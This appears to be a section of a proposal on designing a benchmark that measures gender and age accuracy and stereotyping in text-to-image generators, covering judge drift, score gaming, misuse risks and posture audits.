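### Keeping the benchmark current

Developers may train on public prompts, deliberately or not. The organisers could keep half of the prompts private and replace that half every year, which is easy when a program draws the prompts from lists. They could publish each retired half, with its pictures and labels, so that outsiders can check old results. If a generator did much better on the public half than on the private one, it was probably trained on the public prompts.

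Models used as judges also go out of date. Kamath and colleagues tested three vision-language models released between August 2024 and September 2025. When they asked one overall question per picture, each model's judgments matched people's well for pictures from generators older than the model, but progressively less well for pictures from newer ones. Asking separate questions about each part of the prompt reduced the decline, though they warn that a larger change in the pictures could bring it back.

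So whenever a new generator enters the benchmark, people should label at least 300 of its pictures of men and 300 of women. If the judge gets all of them right, its error rate on that generator is probably below 1% for each gender. The labeled pictures then go into the judge track.

Kamath and colleagues recommend open models as judges because companies can change or withdraw closed ones. When the organisers replace the judge, they should run both the old and new judges on all stored pictures and rescore every generator. Otherwise, a change of judge could look like progress in the generators.

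The results should also state whether a language model rewrote the prompts first. With rewriting, the share of FLUX.1 pictures that matched every part of a GenEval 2 prompt rose from 15.3% to 29.5%. The benchmark must always compare pictures with the original prompt, because the rewriter can also cause errors, for example by dropping "60-year-old".

### Are simple prompts already solved?

The gender tests may be too easy. Three of the generators that Chakraborty and colleagues tested drew the requested gender every time, and a benchmark on which every generator scores 100% is a waste of money. The organisers should therefore spend their budget in stages. They could start with 300 pictures per gender from the main set and move on to the harder sets if a generator makes no errors. They would need all 2,300 only to compare generators that make errors.

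Benchmark designers can adjust the difficulty of their prompts. In *FineGRAIN*, generators wrote a text of three tokens (words or parts of words) correctly 52% of the time and a text of ten tokens 13.6% of the time, and they never wrote a text of fifty tokens correctly. A gender test could be made harder by adding a second person or covering more of the face, but viewers can't see an error in a fully hidden face. Kamath and colleagues state the general rule that prompts should be hard for the generator but not for the judge.

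The objection doesn't apply to age. In the largest test with exact ages, faces were typically three to five years off, and nobody has published comparable figures for newer generators.

### Longer hair and deeper wrinkles

A developer could raise the gender score by giving every woman long hair, heavy make-up and a low neckline. Generators already tend to depict women this way. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) found that Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 3.5 both repeatedly generated women with exposed skin, whatever else the prompt specified. Dinkar and colleagues found that prompts with flattering features produced less realistic and more exaggerated pictures, particularly of women.

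Exaggerating age would cost points, since a 60-year-old who looks 75 has an error of +15 years. Gender has no such penalty, so the design has to limit the incentive:

- A majority vote decides. A woman whom three of five viewers recognise counts as much as one whom all five recognise.
- The set with appearances against type names the hairstyle. Long hair is then an error when the prompt describes a woman with a shaved head.
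- The results list how often long hair, make-up and bare shoulders appear when the prompt doesn't mention them, so a rise in accuracy that comes from exaggeration will show.

A benchmark needs to score people whose gender is unclear with particular care. When Chakraborty and colleagues made generators show men and women in more similar ways, the visible signs of gender, such as hair length and make-up, became 4 to 17% weaker. Claude also labelled more of the women as unclear. If a benchmark counted unclear pictures as errors, a generator would lose points for becoming less stereotyped.

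More visible signs of age would sometimes improve an image. *The Digital Mirror* (2025) examined generated pictures of people at work and found greying hair in only four of 192 women. In pictures from the generator Ideogram, 45% of the men but 19% of the women had wrinkles or grey hair. The prompts didn't set the people's ages, so some of the gap may be because the women were younger. A test with exact ages in its prompts could show whether a woman who is supposed to be 60 looks 60.

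These rules reduce the incentive to exaggerate but don't remove it, especially if developers train directly on the score.

### Better software for classifying real people

The judge track would rank models by how well they read gender from appearance. A company could use the top-ranked model on photographs of real people, causing the harms that Keyes and others describe.

The organisers can limit this by testing existing models instead of training a new classifier, and by keeping the current labels on a server that returns only scores, so that nobody can train on them. Publishing retired pictures conflicts with that secrecy, so they might release the labels for those pictures only to researchers who agree not to build classifiers. The ranking would still help anyone looking for such software, and it would give developers a reason to improve their models' scores.

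This objection is valid, and only doing without automatic judges would fully answer it. With five viewers per picture, that would take about 48,000 human answers for each generator, which is feasible for a single study of a few generators but expensive for a benchmark that adds new ones all year. A team that worries more about misuse than about cost could still use only human viewers, or run a smaller test.

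### The man works and the woman poses

A picture can show the requested gender and still be stereotyped. Chakraborty and colleagues used an audit called POSE to measure this in their pairs of men and women. A vision-language model described each person's activity, gaze, expression, posture, framing, clothes, grooming and objects, without mentioning gender. From these descriptions, the researchers compiled 533 to 599 visual details per generator, such as "holding a tool", and checked every picture for them.

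In these pictures, all four generators showed women less often than men doing the job or looking at their work, and more often idle or posing. The men were shown with the tools, including the fire hose, the mop and the judge's gavel. PixArt-Σ drew the man doing the work in 18 of 20 occupations. A wrong-gender rate would show almost nothing wrong with these pictures.

The differences in activity and head position appeared only when the prompt named a job, and differences in posture and related features were generally larger in jobs with few women. The direction of these differences is more certain than their size. Stable Diffusion 3.5 showed women performing a task less often than men, by 6 percentage points according to Gemini and 19 according to Claude.

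Newer commercial generators may have a similar problem. *EmergencyBias* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven generators, including GPT-Image-1.5 and Seedream-5, with prompts for a bystander at an accident, fire or flood. The bystander helped in 61.5% of pictures when the prompt specified a man and 55.6% when it specified a woman. That difference could be chance, because the design suggests about 420 pictures per gender, which would give a margin of error of nearly 7 points.

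The judges can also introduce errors. Tang and colleagues compared the majority answer of three models with human labels on 400 pictures. The models agreed with people about posture 83% of the time, but the agreement rates for men and women differed by 9 percentage points. A gap between men's and women's posture scores could therefore come from the judges.

This objection stands too, because no improvement to the gender measure would make it detect posture. Combining gender and posture in one score would be worse, since a picture can show a woman posing and still get her gender right, and a good result on one could hide a bad result on the other. The benchmark can help by using the same seed for the man and the woman in each pair, where the generator allows it, and by publishing retired pictures for posture audits. Each generator needs its own audit, because POSE found only weak agreement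 between its four generators' results on which jobs had the largest gaps.

### Would a general test do?

GenEval 2, *FineGRAIN* and Arena-T2I Hard can't replace a test of gender and age, because none scores either one separately. GenEval 2 is also too small. Even if all 800 of its prompts described a person, half men and half women, 400 pictures per gender would be slightly too few to tell a 5% error rate from a 10% one.

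The quickest way to get results might be to extend an existing general test, because its organisers already run new generators and collect human labels. They would need to add prompts that specify people's exact ages, ask about gender and age in separate questions, and publish the results separately for men and women. 300 prompts for each gender would be enough to reveal any generator that gets several percent of them wrong.
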